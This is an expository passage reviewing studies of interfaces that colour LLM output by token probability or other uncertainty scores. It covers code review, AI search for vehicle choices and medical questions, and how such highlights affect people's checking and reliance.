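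### One marked word, several readings

Suppose that a chatbot writes "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" and the interface puts a coloured background behind "1867". Without a legend, a reader could take the mark in at least six ways:

| Reading | What the reader might do |
|---|---|
| Important | Memorise the date |
| True | Believe the date |
| Doubtful | Look the date up before using it |
| Checked | Skip looking it up, because someone or something already has |
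| Sourced | Assume that a document gives this date |
| Clickable | Click on it to find out more |

A reader who takes the mark to mean "checked" will trust a date that a reader who takes it to mean "doubtful" would question. If the designer meant it as a warning, the first reader is worse off than with no mark, because an unmarked date would not have looked verified. Taking the mark to mean "important" is less obviously wrong but can also mislead, because the reader may memorise a detail they should have questioned.

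Even two displays based on the same probabilities can colour the same word differently. Suppose that a model treats each year as one token, gives "1867" a probability of 0.6 and "1866" a probability of 0.03, and ranks them first and third. GLTR would colour either year green, because both are among the top ten. Berry's tool would colour the correct year, 1867, pale yellow and 1866 red. Neither tool checks the date against a record of Curie's birth, so if the model gave "1866" a high probability, neither would mark it as unusual.

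Low probability can also point to a problem with the wording alone. In *Llama-Annotate*, Schultheis and John (2024) present a tool that shows each token's probability and suggest using it as a spellchecker. If the sentence about Curie's birthplace misspelled Warsaw as "Warsow", the tool might mark the word as improbable, and the mark would be useful even though the claim is true.

The readings "sourced" and "clickable" come from the links and numbered citations in many chatbots' answers. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers significantly more when they came with citations. One example answer gave the distance to the Moon, followed by five linked numbers. Coloured text can look like a link, so some of this trust might carry over to words that an interface colours for another reason, but the experiment did not test coloured words.

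Other interfaces use red for low probability and green for high, or use colour to show whether a web source supports a sentence. A legend can explain any of these schemes, but only to people who read it. The students who tested GLTR had a tutorial before they saw the colours, but most chatbot users don't get one.

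## Highlighting improbable tokens in code: a study of 30 programmers

OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out the company's models, once had a setting called "Show Probabilities" that coloured tokens by their probability. Users could highlight improbable tokens, probable ones or, as the forum thread *Playground no longer highlights prompt text* mentions, the "full spectrum". According to Zero To Mastery's course note *Word Guessing Machines?*, OpenAI later removed the display. Some tools for developers still colour tokens this way. One in Microsoft's *LogProbs* documentation prints probable tokens in blue and improbable ones in red.

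In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether highlighting improbable tokens helps people find mistakes in computer code. In a short 2022 version of the paper, Vasconcelos and colleagues reasoned that it might, because improbable code is unconventional and unconventional code may be faulty. The highlights did not help, but programmers worked faster when the display instead marked the tokens that other programmers had changed.

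### The same code with different highlights

The 30 participants all worked for one large US technology company and had experience programming in Python. They did three short tasks from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. In "Ugly Number", the program must check whether a number has any prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5. In "Base 7", it must convert a number to base 7, and in "Most Common Word", it must find the most frequent word in a text, leaving out banned words. Every participant received the same flawed solution to each task, written by Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Participants had ten minutes per task to correct the code, and could check it with unit tests, which run a program on set inputs and compare its output with the right answer.

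Each participant did one task without highlights, one with highlights on every token whose probability was below 0.694, and one with highlights from an "edit model". To build this model, Vasconcelos and colleagues had first asked nine other programmers to correct the same solutions, six for each task. A token's edit probability was the share of those six who changed or deleted it, and the display highlighted tokens that at least four had edited. They chose the 0.694 threshold so that both displays would highlight about the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters in total.

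| Average result | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Other tokens left unchanged | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Rated usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

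Participants were significantly faster with edit highlights than with probability highlights. They were also faster with edit highlights than with none, but that difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.066). The small difference between probability highlights and none could easily be due to chance (p = 0.511). The ten-minute limit probably hid part of the effect, since 70% of participants ran out of time without highlights or with probability highlights, compared with 44% with edit highlights. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant, although they look large.

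Programmers would have edited some of the highlighted tokens anyway, so Vasconcelos and colleagues compared the survival rates in the table with those of the same tokens when nothing was highlighted. The tokens marked by the edit model survived 53.5% of the time without highlights and 35.3% with them. For the improbable tokens, the figures were 76.8% and 73.9%. Participants mostly looked at the probability highlights and left the code as it was, or ignored them, and one called them noise.

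### Why probability marked the wrong places

As described earlier, equally good tokens share the probability, and new variable names are a clear example. If a model gives "count", "total" and "result" 0.3 each, a display that marks tokens below 0.694 will mark whichever name the model picks, although all three work. In the study, the probability display often marked new variable names, comparison operators such as "<=", and the words that begin or end a block of code, all places where a programmer could reasonably have written something else.

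In Base 7, for example, the probability display highlighted "class", "if", "else" and "return", which were all correct. It did not highlight the only error that the unit tests could detect, an extra "0" that the program added to every output. The edit display highlighted only that error.

The solution to Ugly Number had more obvious errors. It used the keyword "end", which Python doesn't have, wrote "true" and "false" without capitals, and named the function "is_ugly" when the task required "isUgly". The probability display highlighted none of these errors, but it did highlight the word "def", which was correct. Codex had probably switched to Ruby, another programming language, in which "end" closes a block and "true" has no capital. As with the forking tokens described earlier, this early choice would have made the later errors probable, since "end" is a likely token after several lines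 of Ruby.

Probability was somewhat informative. In Most Common Word, it marked one of the two real errors, a misused function called "fromkeys". But it also marked a comment and some correct code, and participants had no way to tell which highlight was useful.

### What the programmers wanted

After the tasks, the researchers interviewed the participants and showed them pictures of other designs. Most disliked a single confidence score for the whole program, because it wouldn't help them find the error. One expected to throw the program away if the score was low. Nearly all rejected exact percentages for individual tokens because they found them distracting and hard to interpret. Some liked shading in several strengths, which could show them where to look first.

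Highlighting single tokens marked too much of the code. "I don't want to see a sea of color in front of me", one participant said. Some suggested marking whole lines or blocks that do one job, and others wanted a slider or buttons to set the threshold themselves. If the model was very uncertain, they preferred no suggestion to one covered in highlights.

Many programmers also asked for explanations. Even when a highlight was well placed, they couldn't tell from it whether to delete the token, change it or add something next to it, which may be why the edit highlights got only a neutral rating for usefulness.

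Explanations would not solve every problem, because a display can't highlight code that is missing. In Base 7, deleting the extra "0" was enough to pass the unit tests, but the program still failed on one unusual input that the tests didn't cover. Three of nine participants with edit highlights submitted the code in that state, as did three of ten with probability highlights and two of eleven with none. Those with edit highlights did so after 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 9.05 for those with probability highlights and 7.53 for those with none. The groups are too small to show overreliance, but several participants said in interviews that they took unmarked code to be correct.

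### A best case for the edit model

The edit model was close to an answer key because it was built from people's corrections to the same programs that the participants received. The study therefore shows that well-placed highlights can help, but not that a company could build a model that places them well in new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training one on coding assistants' records of users' edits. Such a model could not learn to mark mistakes that programmers usually overlook.

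The finding about probability doesn't depend on how realistic the edit model was, but it has other limits. Only 8 to 12 people used each display on each task, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The participants came from one company, more than half had never used an AI coding assistant, and the tasks were short puzzles rather than everyday work. Codex dates from 2022 and is far weaker than current models. This kind of display may also be less useful for code than for other tasks, because similar highlighting helped people in the AI search study described in the next section.

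Microsoft, where most of the researchers worked, now presents edit highlights as a design example in *Visual uncertainty highlighting*. The page warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises testing them with a system's actual users.

### Calibration of code models

Later research has tested the assumption behind the Playground's colours without human participants. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, had GPT-4o and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters write more than 1,300 programs each. When a program failed its tests, stronger models looked for the smallest change that would make it pass. Tokens that had to change counted as wrong, and the rest as right. The AUROC then shows how well a score separates the two:

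| Score for each token | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Confidence the model states for each line | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Agreement among several programs | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Classifier trained on a 7B model's activations | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Token probability barely beat chance for Qwen and was weak for GPT-4o, which fits what the programmers experienced. The classifier did best, but it had been trained on programs similar to the ones it was tested on. When Gros and Devanbu trained it only on other kinds of problems and then tested it on functions from real software projects, its AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.60.

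*AdaDec* (2025) offers some evidence in favour of probability, finding that models are more uncertain at the points where their code departs from a correct solution. Highlighting improbable tokens can still work poorly, because wrong tokens are rare. Suppose a program has 200 tokens, 4 of them wrong, and a display highlights 3 of the wrong tokens and 30 of the correct ones. A wrong token is then about five times as likely to be highlighted as a correct one, but 30 of the 33 highlights are false alarms.

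Probability is not much better for predicting whether a whole program will work. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of programming tasks. On the two simpler sets, programs that failed had almost the same average token probability as programs that passed. On the third, which involves many software libraries, the average was higher in failed programs for two of the models. CodeLlama's failed programs averaged 0.956 and its successful ones 0.943. The least probable tenth of the tokens also averaged higher in the failed programs (0.730) than in the successful ones (0.602).

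*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) argues that averages are misleading because most of the uncertainty is in a few decisive tokens. It proposes scoring a program by its most uncertain positions. The CodeLlama figures suggest this method won't work for every model.

Recalibration doesn't help much either. On one of the simpler sets, CodeLlama passed the tests on 46% of tasks, and using its average token probability as the chance of success gave a Brier score of 0.459. Rescaling the probabilities lowered this to 0.248. But always answering 46% would also score 0.46 × 0.54 = 0.248, so the rescaled scores were about as useless for choosing between programs as the constant 0.71 in the earlier example. In *Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026), the same researchers similarly found that, for models that look for defects in existing code, standard corrections often improved calibration without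 making it easier to decide which predictions to accept.

Post-training adds to the overconfidence. Rathnasuriya and Yang report that it raised the average token probability of failed programs by the model OpenCoder from 0.87 to 0.92, with no clear change in how well probability separated failures from successes. Post-training also raised DeepSeek-Coder's confidence in its failures, but it improved that separation, measured by AUROC, from 0.44 to 0.57. All of these models are small, so the figures may not apply to the largest current ones.

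### From uncertain tokens to important choices

Some newer tools start from the model's uncertainty but try to filter out the harmless cases. *HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) presents a coding assistant in which a second model judges how much each alternative token would change the program. The assistant highlights an uncertain choice of function for protecting passwords, but not an uncertain variable name. Clicking on a highlight shows the alternatives, with a short explanation of each.

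Eighteen programmers, most of them students, did security-related tasks with HiLDe and with an ordinary assistant that used the same model. Their code averaged 2.67 vulnerabilities with HiLDe and 3.89 without it. They also spent about 76 seconds on each suggestion before accepting it, compared with 36 without HiLDe. Vasconcelos and colleagues' participants had seen little use in alternatives for single tokens, but HiLDe also shows what the rest of the line would look like with each alternative and explains the difference. Because HiLDe combined highlights, alternatives and explanations, it's unclear from the experiment how much the highlights contributed.

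Another approach is to leave a gap instead of a doubtful token. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Guessing to Placeholding*, examined 3 million interactions with a coding assistant. In 61% of them, the programmer either edited an accepted suggestion or rejected it and then wrote something very similar, which suggests that many suggestions were wrong only in places. If a token has probability p of being what the programmer wants, a guess has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, where C is the effort of correcting a wrong token. Leaving a gap costs a fixed effort G to fill, so it is the better choice when

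p < 1 − G/C

If filling a gap takes 2 seconds and correcting a mistake takes 5, the model should leave a gap whenever p is below 0.6. A variable name at 0.3 would become a gap, which is reasonable because the programmer may well prefer another name even though the model's choice would work. The rule misses mistakes with a high p, like the extra "0" in Base 7. Zhu and colleagues trained models on records of real edits, much as Vasconcelos and colleagues had proposed, instead of applying a fixed threshold. They estimate that the gaps reduced editing effort by 19% to 50%.

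Coding assistants now often change many files at once, which makes it harder for reviewers to know where to look. Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, held workshops with 17 professionals who review such changes. A central complaint was that the assistant presents all its code with equal confidence, so reviewers have to read all of it closely. The designs they sketched marked risk by line and by file, and showed a second AI model's verdicts as red, yellow and green lights. Risk was measured by how rarely programmers had changed a line or file in the past, not by token probability. In a survey of 43 practitioners who had watched a demonstration of the resulting prototype but had not used it to look for errors, 67% expected it to help them judge whether code was trustworthy.

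## Red and green numbers in AI search: a study of vehicle choices

Highlights based on token probability helped people who used an AI search tool to compare cars, although they had not helped programmers find errors. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) found that marking doubtful measurements in red at least doubled the share of correct choices on a hard question, mainly because it led people to ask the tool again. The study shows that people can use a good warning, but because the researchers had set up the tool so that low probability would coincide with error, it does not show that token probability provides one.

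### Ordinary search and AI search

The Microsoft Research team ran two experiments in spring 2023. Participants imagined running a delivery service and chose between two sport utility vehicles (SUVs). The better SUV was the one with more cargo space for its length when all seats except the driver's were folded down.

In the first experiment, 90 people recruited online made five such choices. Some used a search engine that returned links from Bing. Others used an AI tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences and gave no sources. The fifth choice involved the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the tool often gave the cargo space with the seats up. An error like this can reverse the choice. In an invented example, one SUV has 90 cubic feet of cargo space and is 190 inches long, while another has 60 cubic feet and is 180 inches long. Their ratios are 0.47 and 0.33, so the first is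 the better choice. If the tool gives the first SUV only 45 cubic feet, its ratio drops to 0.24 and the second appears better.

| Average result | Ordinary search | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per choice | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the first four choices | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on the fifth choice | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

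Both groups rated the reliability of their results about equally highly, so the AI users were probably unaware of the errors.

On the fifth choice, only 47% of the AI users chose correctly, slightly worse than a coin toss, because they chose whichever vehicle the tool favoured. Of the 51 AI users, 30 made a single query. The tool gave 23 of them a wrong answer, and all 23 chose the wrong vehicle. Most of these 23 had pasted in the question from the instructions. The other seven, who had mostly reworded the question, got a correct answer and chose correctly. Ten people made two queries, and four of them got wrong answers and chose wrongly. The remaining 11 made at least four queries, got only correct answers and chose correctly. The 47% therefore reflects how often the tool was right. Nobody asked again about a wrong figure, although an earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional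 and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), describes the cargo space as abnormally small for such a vehicle.

### Adding the colours

All 120 participants in the second experiment used an AI tool built on the older GPT-3, because OpenAI did not then provide token probabilities for GPT-3.5. They made three choices, with the hard one last. One group saw plain text. A second group saw measurements marked red if their token probability was 50% or less and green if it was higher. A third group saw only the red marks. The researchers had also tried schemes with more colours, but these worked less well in pilot tests.

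The tool based the probability on only part of each number. It used the token "47" for 47.2 and "248" for a number below 1, such as 0.248. Once a wrong cargo figure is in the text, the ratio that participants needed can be very probable if it is calculated from that figure, so an answer could show the cargo figure in red and the equally wrong ratio in green.

| Average result | No colours | Red only | Red and green |
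|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the hard choice | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Queries on the hard choice | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Rating of reliability (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Both colour schemes significantly improved accuracy on the hard choice. Each group had roughly 40 members, so the gap between the two schemes amounts to about two people and is no evidence that green helped. On the two easy choices, accuracy was high in all three groups. The differences in ratings were not statistically significant.

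The improvement is large, but 53% and 58% are still close to the 50% expected by chance. Without colours, people did much worse than chance because the tool led them to the wrong vehicle. The experiment had no group using ordinary search. In the first experiment, 93% of choices made with ordinary search were correct on a comparison that also involved the 4Runner.

People with colours did better mainly because they checked more. Spatharioti and colleagues looked at participants whose first query asked for the whole comparison, and counted how many then asked a meaningful follow-up question:

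| Display | Second choice, tool right | Third choice, tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No colours | 2 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Either colour scheme | 5 of 24 | 15 of 31 |

Among people who saw the colours, 21% asked a meaningful follow-up question when the tool was right, and 48% did when it was wrong. The share was 11% in both cases among people who saw no colours. Even so, 16 of the 31 people who saw colours asked no such question about the wrong answer, which helps to explain why accuracy remained so low.

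Because checking took time, people who saw colours spent longer on the hard choice than those who didn't, and the red-and-green group was also slightly slower on the easy ones. In their comments, people who saw colours were more likely to complain that the tool gave no sources, perhaps because the colours had made them think about reliability.

The red marks may also have worked partly because the wrong figure was implausible. According to the 2023 version, the typical error was again a very small cargo space for a large SUV. People rarely followed up on the small number when it wasn't red, but did so more often when it was. The experiment doesn't show whether a red mark would have the same effect on a wrong figure that looks reasonable.

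### How low probability came to coincide with error

Spatharioti and colleagues put the true measurements into a hidden part of the prompt for every query except the first query of the hard choice. GPT-3 could copy these figures, so its answers were mostly correct and highly probable. For the one query without them, it had to rely on its training, and it often gave wrong figures with low probability. The colours therefore largely showed whether the prompt had included the measurements.

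The same arrangement made asking again an effective check, because the model had the true figures from the second query onwards. With an ordinary tool, asking again would not guarantee a correct answer. At a temperature of zero, which the researchers used, a model normally gives the same answer to the same prompt, so someone who repeated the question word for word would usually see the same wrong figure. Even at higher temperatures, models can repeat their mistakes confidently.

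In a small study reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sixteen people answered questions with the help of ChatGPT, then tried follow-up prompts such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, and one reason they gave for higher confidence was seeing ChatGPT repeat its answer. Checking sources seemed more useful. People had checked sources in 7 of the 11 cases where they answered correctly although ChatGPT had been wrong.

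The set-up suited Spatharioti and colleagues' question of whether people notice and act on a warning. They caution that token probabilities may be poorly calibrated. Microsoft's *Uncertainty highlighting* nevertheless presents the method to designers as an example of highlighting tokens with low generation probabilities. A designer who copied the colours without the true measurements would probably get a much less reliable warning.

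### One hundred coloured figures

An invented example shows what a less reliable signal would mean for a reader. Suppose that an AI tool gives 100 figures, of which 90 are right and 10 wrong, and that the display marks 9 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones in red:

| Colour | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 9 | 5 | 36% |
| Green | 81 | 5 | 6% |
| All figures | 90 | 10 | 10% |

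A red figure is about six times as likely to be wrong as a green one, so the colours are informative. A reader who checks all 14 red figures finds half of the errors, whereas 14 random checks would find one or two. But most of the red figures are right, and 5 of the 86 green ones are wrong.

Whether colours leave the reader with fewer errors depends on what they would have done without them. A reader who checked 30 figures at random would find about 3 errors and miss about 7, while one who checked only the red figures would miss 5. If only 2 of the wrong figures were red, along with 12 right ones, a reader who checked only the red figures would miss 8 errors, more than with random checking, but would make fewer than half as many checks.

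Real claims can be harder to sort than the figures in this example. In *SpanUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) had people judge 2,000 claims written by a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and 18.6% of the claims were wrong. After the researchers removed the 20% of claims with the highest average entropy in the model's token probabilities, 15.2% of the rest were still wrong. For every 100 claims, a display that marked those 20 in red would flag about 6 of the 19 errors, and about 12 of the 80 green claims would be wrong. A classifier that the researchers trained on the model's activations would flag about 10 errors with the same number of red marks.

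### What green adds to a false figure

In the invented example, a green figure has a 6% chance of being wrong, down from 10%. This is useful, but readers may think green means that someone has checked the figure. A false figure can therefore be more persuasive in green than in plain text, even if green figures are more accurate on average.

Leaving out the green may not fully solve the problem, because people can also draw conclusions from a missing warning. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that putting warnings on some false news headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate. According to Engineers Ireland's *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news*, the two experiments had 6,739 participants, and the effect disappeared when true stories carried a "Verified" tag.

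That remedy doesn't apply to green figures. The "Verified" tags marked true stories, while green in the vehicle study meant only that one token had a probability above 50%. Readers who see only red marks might infer that an unmarked false figure is right, but a display that colours the false figure green appears to endorse it. Spatharioti and colleagues did not measure how people respond to false green figures, which their set-up would have made less common, so the similar accuracy of the two colour groups is weak evidence that green is harmless.

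### Why the result differs from the coding study

The search display coloured only measurements, and participants could check each one separately. When a question specifies the vehicle, the unit and whether the seats are up or down, only one figure is right, so a low probability is some reason for doubt. In the code that Vasconcelos and colleagues used, however, many of the marked tokens had equally good alternatives.

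Acting on a mark was also easier in the search study. A follow-up query took little effort and returned a figure that the participant could use straight away. The programmers had unit tests, but they couldn't tell from a failed test whether or how to repair the marked token.

The clearest difference was in the quality of the signal. Spatharioti and colleagues supplied the true measurements, so red marks were likely to appear where the tool was wrong. In this respect, their display is more like the coding study's helpful edit highlights than its probability highlights. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2019 study with a similar pattern, in which good highlights saved people time and effort on a classification task and poor ones made them less accurate.

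The search and coding studies differ in all of these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. An experiment in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) suggests what happens when people can't easily check the advice they get. The 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong by design. One group saw tokens with a probability below about 37% in red and those between 37% and 61% in pink. Participants could not ask the model anything, and the researchers told them not to consult other sources.

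The highlights did not improve performance on either task. On the logic questions, they made people more cautious about all advice. Among people whose first answer differed from the advice, the share who resisted wrong advice rose from 44% to 62%, while the share who accepted correct advice fell from 66% to 52%, though this fall was not statistically significant. A plain reminder to verify the advice worked better on these questions, raising the share who resisted wrong advice to 56% and the share who accepted correct advice to 71%.

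People who saw the highlights also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw plain text did. Bo and colleagues suggest that the red may have caused too much doubt, and that marking very probable tokens in green might offset this. On the logic questions, however, green could mark fluent arguments for wrong answers, and there would be no follow-up query to expose the errors.

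## Marking uncertainty by word, step or answer: a study of medical questions

The displays in the coding and vehicle studies marked single tokens or figures. A display can also score each step of an argument or give the whole answer one score. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared all three on medical questions and found that none made people more accurate. People who saw a heatmap over the words agreed with the AI more often than people who saw plain text, and people who saw a score for each step checked the AI's sources less.

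Uncertainty scores for single words and for whole answers both have drawbacks. In *SpanUQ*, Zhang and colleagues use the example "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901". (She won it in 1903.) Scoring each word gives meaningless scores for "was" and "a", and can make "physicist" look doubtful just because it was hard to predict. A single uncertainty score of 0.52 for the whole answer combines the right claims with the wrong one. Scores for phrases would be more useful: 0.08 for "Polish physicist", 0.12 for "the Nobel Prize" and 0.81 for "1901".

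### The same answers in four displays

Villavicencio and colleagues recruited 275 people in the United States and analysed results from the 192 who passed their screening and attention checks, 48 in each of four groups. Nearly all had a university degree, and none had a medical job. Everyone answered the same eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether fever is a common symptom of jock itch, with the help of answers written in advance by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong. Before deciding, participants could open links listed under the answer or search Google in a side panel.

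The text of each answer was the same for all groups. One group saw it plain, and the others also saw uncertainty scores:

- **Words.** The researchers averaged the log-probabilities of a word's tokens and computed 1 − exp(average). A word made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 gets an uncertainty of 1 − √0.36 = 0.4. Darker red meant more uncertainty, and a slider set the level above which words were coloured.
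- **Steps.** GPT-4o mini split its answer into a main claim and arguments for and against it, and stated an uncertainty for each. After adjusting these scores with a published method, the researchers showed them in a diagram that linked the arguments to the claim.
- **Whole answer.** GPT-4o mini stated one percentage, which appeared as a red bar.

The researchers compared the displays to avoid obvious conflicts between them, but did not choose answers based on how good their scores were. The table gives estimates from statistical models that account for differences between participants and between questions.

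| Estimate | Plain text | Words | Steps | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 0.674 | 0.730 | 0.669 | 0.657 |
| Agreement when the AI was right | 0.827 | 0.886 | 0.820 | 0.766 |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.519 | 0.551 |
| Accuracy | 0.657 | 0.648 | 0.646 | 0.617 |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.09 |

Overall agreement with the AI was significantly higher with the heatmap than with plain text, rising by about 0.06 both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Because half of the AI's answers were wrong, the gains and losses cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. If the AI were right nine times out of ten, the same increases in agreement would raise accuracy by almost five percentage points, although people would still accept more of its errors.

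The heatmap result could be a chance finding. It only just passed the usual threshold for significance, and the study compared three displays with plain text on ten measures. If none of the displays had any effect, one or two of these 30 comparisons would still be expected to pass.

Participants seem not to have used all the information in the scores for whole answers. The four wrong answers had uncertainties of 42%, 55%, 75% and 87%, while three of the four right ones had 7%, 21% and 52%. On a yes-or-no question, an uncertainty above 50%, taken literally, means the opposite answer is more likely. Someone who reversed every answer with a score above 50% would have got five of these seven questions right, or 71%, while the group that saw the scores was right about 62% of the time on all eight. Seven answers are too few to show that the scores were reliable. Participants also had no way of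 knowing how far to trust them, and some complained they didn't understand where the numbers came from.

### Why marking doubt might raise agreement

People may treat words without a warning colour as endorsed. Pennycook and colleagues found this effect with news headlines and used a probability model to show that it can be rational. A reader who thinks fact-checkers may have looked at a headline should believe it slightly more if it carries no warning. For a heatmap, the same inference is justified only if red words are wrong more often than plain ones, and token probability is often a poor guide to which words are wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues did not ask participants what they took the plain words to mean, so their data can't be used to test this explanation. A direct test would vary the amount of red on the same answer.

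People may also trust a system more when it gives detail, because it seems open about its doubts. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, the small study of follow-up prompts to ChatGPT, participants said that simply getting more information was one reason they felt more confident. The medical study partly tests this idea and gives it little support. A closing questionnaire asked participants whether they understood what the AI's answers were based on and when they might be wrong, and the groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Confidence in the AI's answers was nearly the same with the heatmap (3.62 out of 5) as with plain text (3.58). The step display was also detailed, but it did not raise agreement.

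The heatmap group did not click on links or search the web significantly less than the plain-text group, which gives little support to the simpler explanation that the heatmap made people check less. Some participants called the heatmap an "attention guide", while others called it "visual noise". In Bo and colleagues' experiment with law school questions, similar red highlights made people more cautious about the AI's advice, so colouring words doesn't always raise agreement.

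### Scores that replace checking

Participants clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches when they saw step scores. The estimated rate of link clicks was 0.318 with step scores and 0.557 with plain text, and the rate of web searches was 0.247 compared with 0.342. The size of the drop in link clicks is uncertain. The paper also estimates the step group's click rate as 0.118 when the AI was right and 0.204 when it was wrong, and these can't average to 0.318. Participants with step scores were also more likely to report basing their answer on the AI's. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores as a kind of internal check in place of an external one.

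The step scores may mainly have saved people unnecessary searches. The step group searched the web at an estimated rate of 0.157 when the AI was right and 0.339 when it was wrong, and the second figure is almost the same as the plain-text group's overall rate. But with only eight questions, the difference between the two rates may also come from the particular topics.

Checking was also of limited help in this study. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right. Some links were broken or irrelevant. Others contained useful clues. For example, a source listed under the false claim that the US drug regulator had approved spironolactone for acne was titled "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne", and "off-label" means that the regulator has not approved the drug for that use.

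Other displays are designed to encourage checking. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 26 creative professionals edited scripts with an AI assistant that quoted research documents. In one version, a green, yellow or red underline showed how closely each quote matched its document, and clicking on it opened the passage. Participants hovered over citations 21.4 times on average with the underlines and 3.5 times without them. But 525 of the 555 hovers in the underlined version were on the underlines themselves, which the other version didn't have, so the higher count doesn't necessarily mean more checking. Participants opened 2.6 documents on average with the underlines and 1.8 without them, a difference that was not significant.

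The underlines did direct attention to the right places. Participants hovered more often over each poorly matched quote than over each well-matched one, and Xu and colleagues found that 79 of the 84 quotes marked yellow or red were wrong. The colours came from comparing the quotes with the documents, which is a much more direct test than token probability.

### What changed besides the unit

Villavicencio and colleagues set out to study granularity, the size of the unit that gets a score, but their displays also differed in other ways. The word scores came from token probabilities, while the model generated the scores for steps and whole answers as text. Word scores appeared in a heatmap, step scores in a diagram and answer scores in a bar. The diagram also rearranged the answer into arguments for and against, which may have affected people even without scores. The higher agreement with the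 heatmap could therefore come from the unit, the type of score, the red shading or some combination.

The researchers argue that real-world constraints call for a different method and graphic at each level of detail, and that forcing a single approach on all three would create unrealistic displays and put some at a disadvantage. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to help a designer choose between typical displays, but it doesn't justify attributing the differences to the level of detail. A more uniform comparison was also possible, since the researchers note that developers can show token probabilities for single words or combine them into a score for each reasoning step or for the whole response.

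An earlier experiment, reported in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024), kept the scores and colours the same but changed the unit they applied to. The participants, 104 employees of a technology company, saw an answer about Beyoncé's films that was about half wrong, next to a Wikipedia paragraph with the correct facts. The researchers wrote the answer and assigned the scores by hand. Participants saw the scores for words and for phrases, each in three designs: colour on everything, colour only on low scores, and numbers with coloured underlines.

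| Display | Average trust in the AI (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 2.63 |
| Phrases, three designs | 3.21 to 3.31 |
| Words, three designs | 3.49 to 3.62 |

All six designs raised trust significantly compared with plain text, but they did not differ significantly from one another. About 53% of participants preferred phrases and 27% preferred words. These results somewhat support the idea that people trust a system more when it points out its own errors. However, everyone saw the plain version first, and trusting a system is different from accepting a wrong answer. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) found that hiding doubtful content or making it vague earned more trust than marking it.

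### What readers find doubtful

The researchers chose the units in all of these displays. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) began by asking readers what they would mark. Twelve daily AI users read long answers by Qwen3-8B about people, historical events and scientific topics, highlighted whatever seemed uncertain and explained why.

The readers marked single dates and terms, whole sentences, and entire passages on subjects they knew little about. They also questioned how pieces of information fitted together. One reader noticed that the text said an object was first detected in 1968 but had already been observed in 1054. A heatmap could easily fail to show such a conflict, because each date can be a probable continuation of its own sentence.

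Readers were suspicious of exact names and numbers, but also of vague wording and passages crammed with details. They usually wanted to look up a doubtful date, but to have the model explain an unclear statement. Some would leave a doubtful point unresolved if it was unimportant or hard to check. Mei and colleagues did not report how often the marked passages were wrong, so the study shows what readers doubt but not how well they detect errors.

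### From marks to a list of things to check

The researchers then built U-Lens, a tool that highlights doubtful words, sentences, passages and relations between statements. It ranks them in a side panel, so a reader with little time can start at the top. Selecting an item opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests what to do, such as searching for a source or asking another model. Readers can also change how many items the tool shows and how much it explains.

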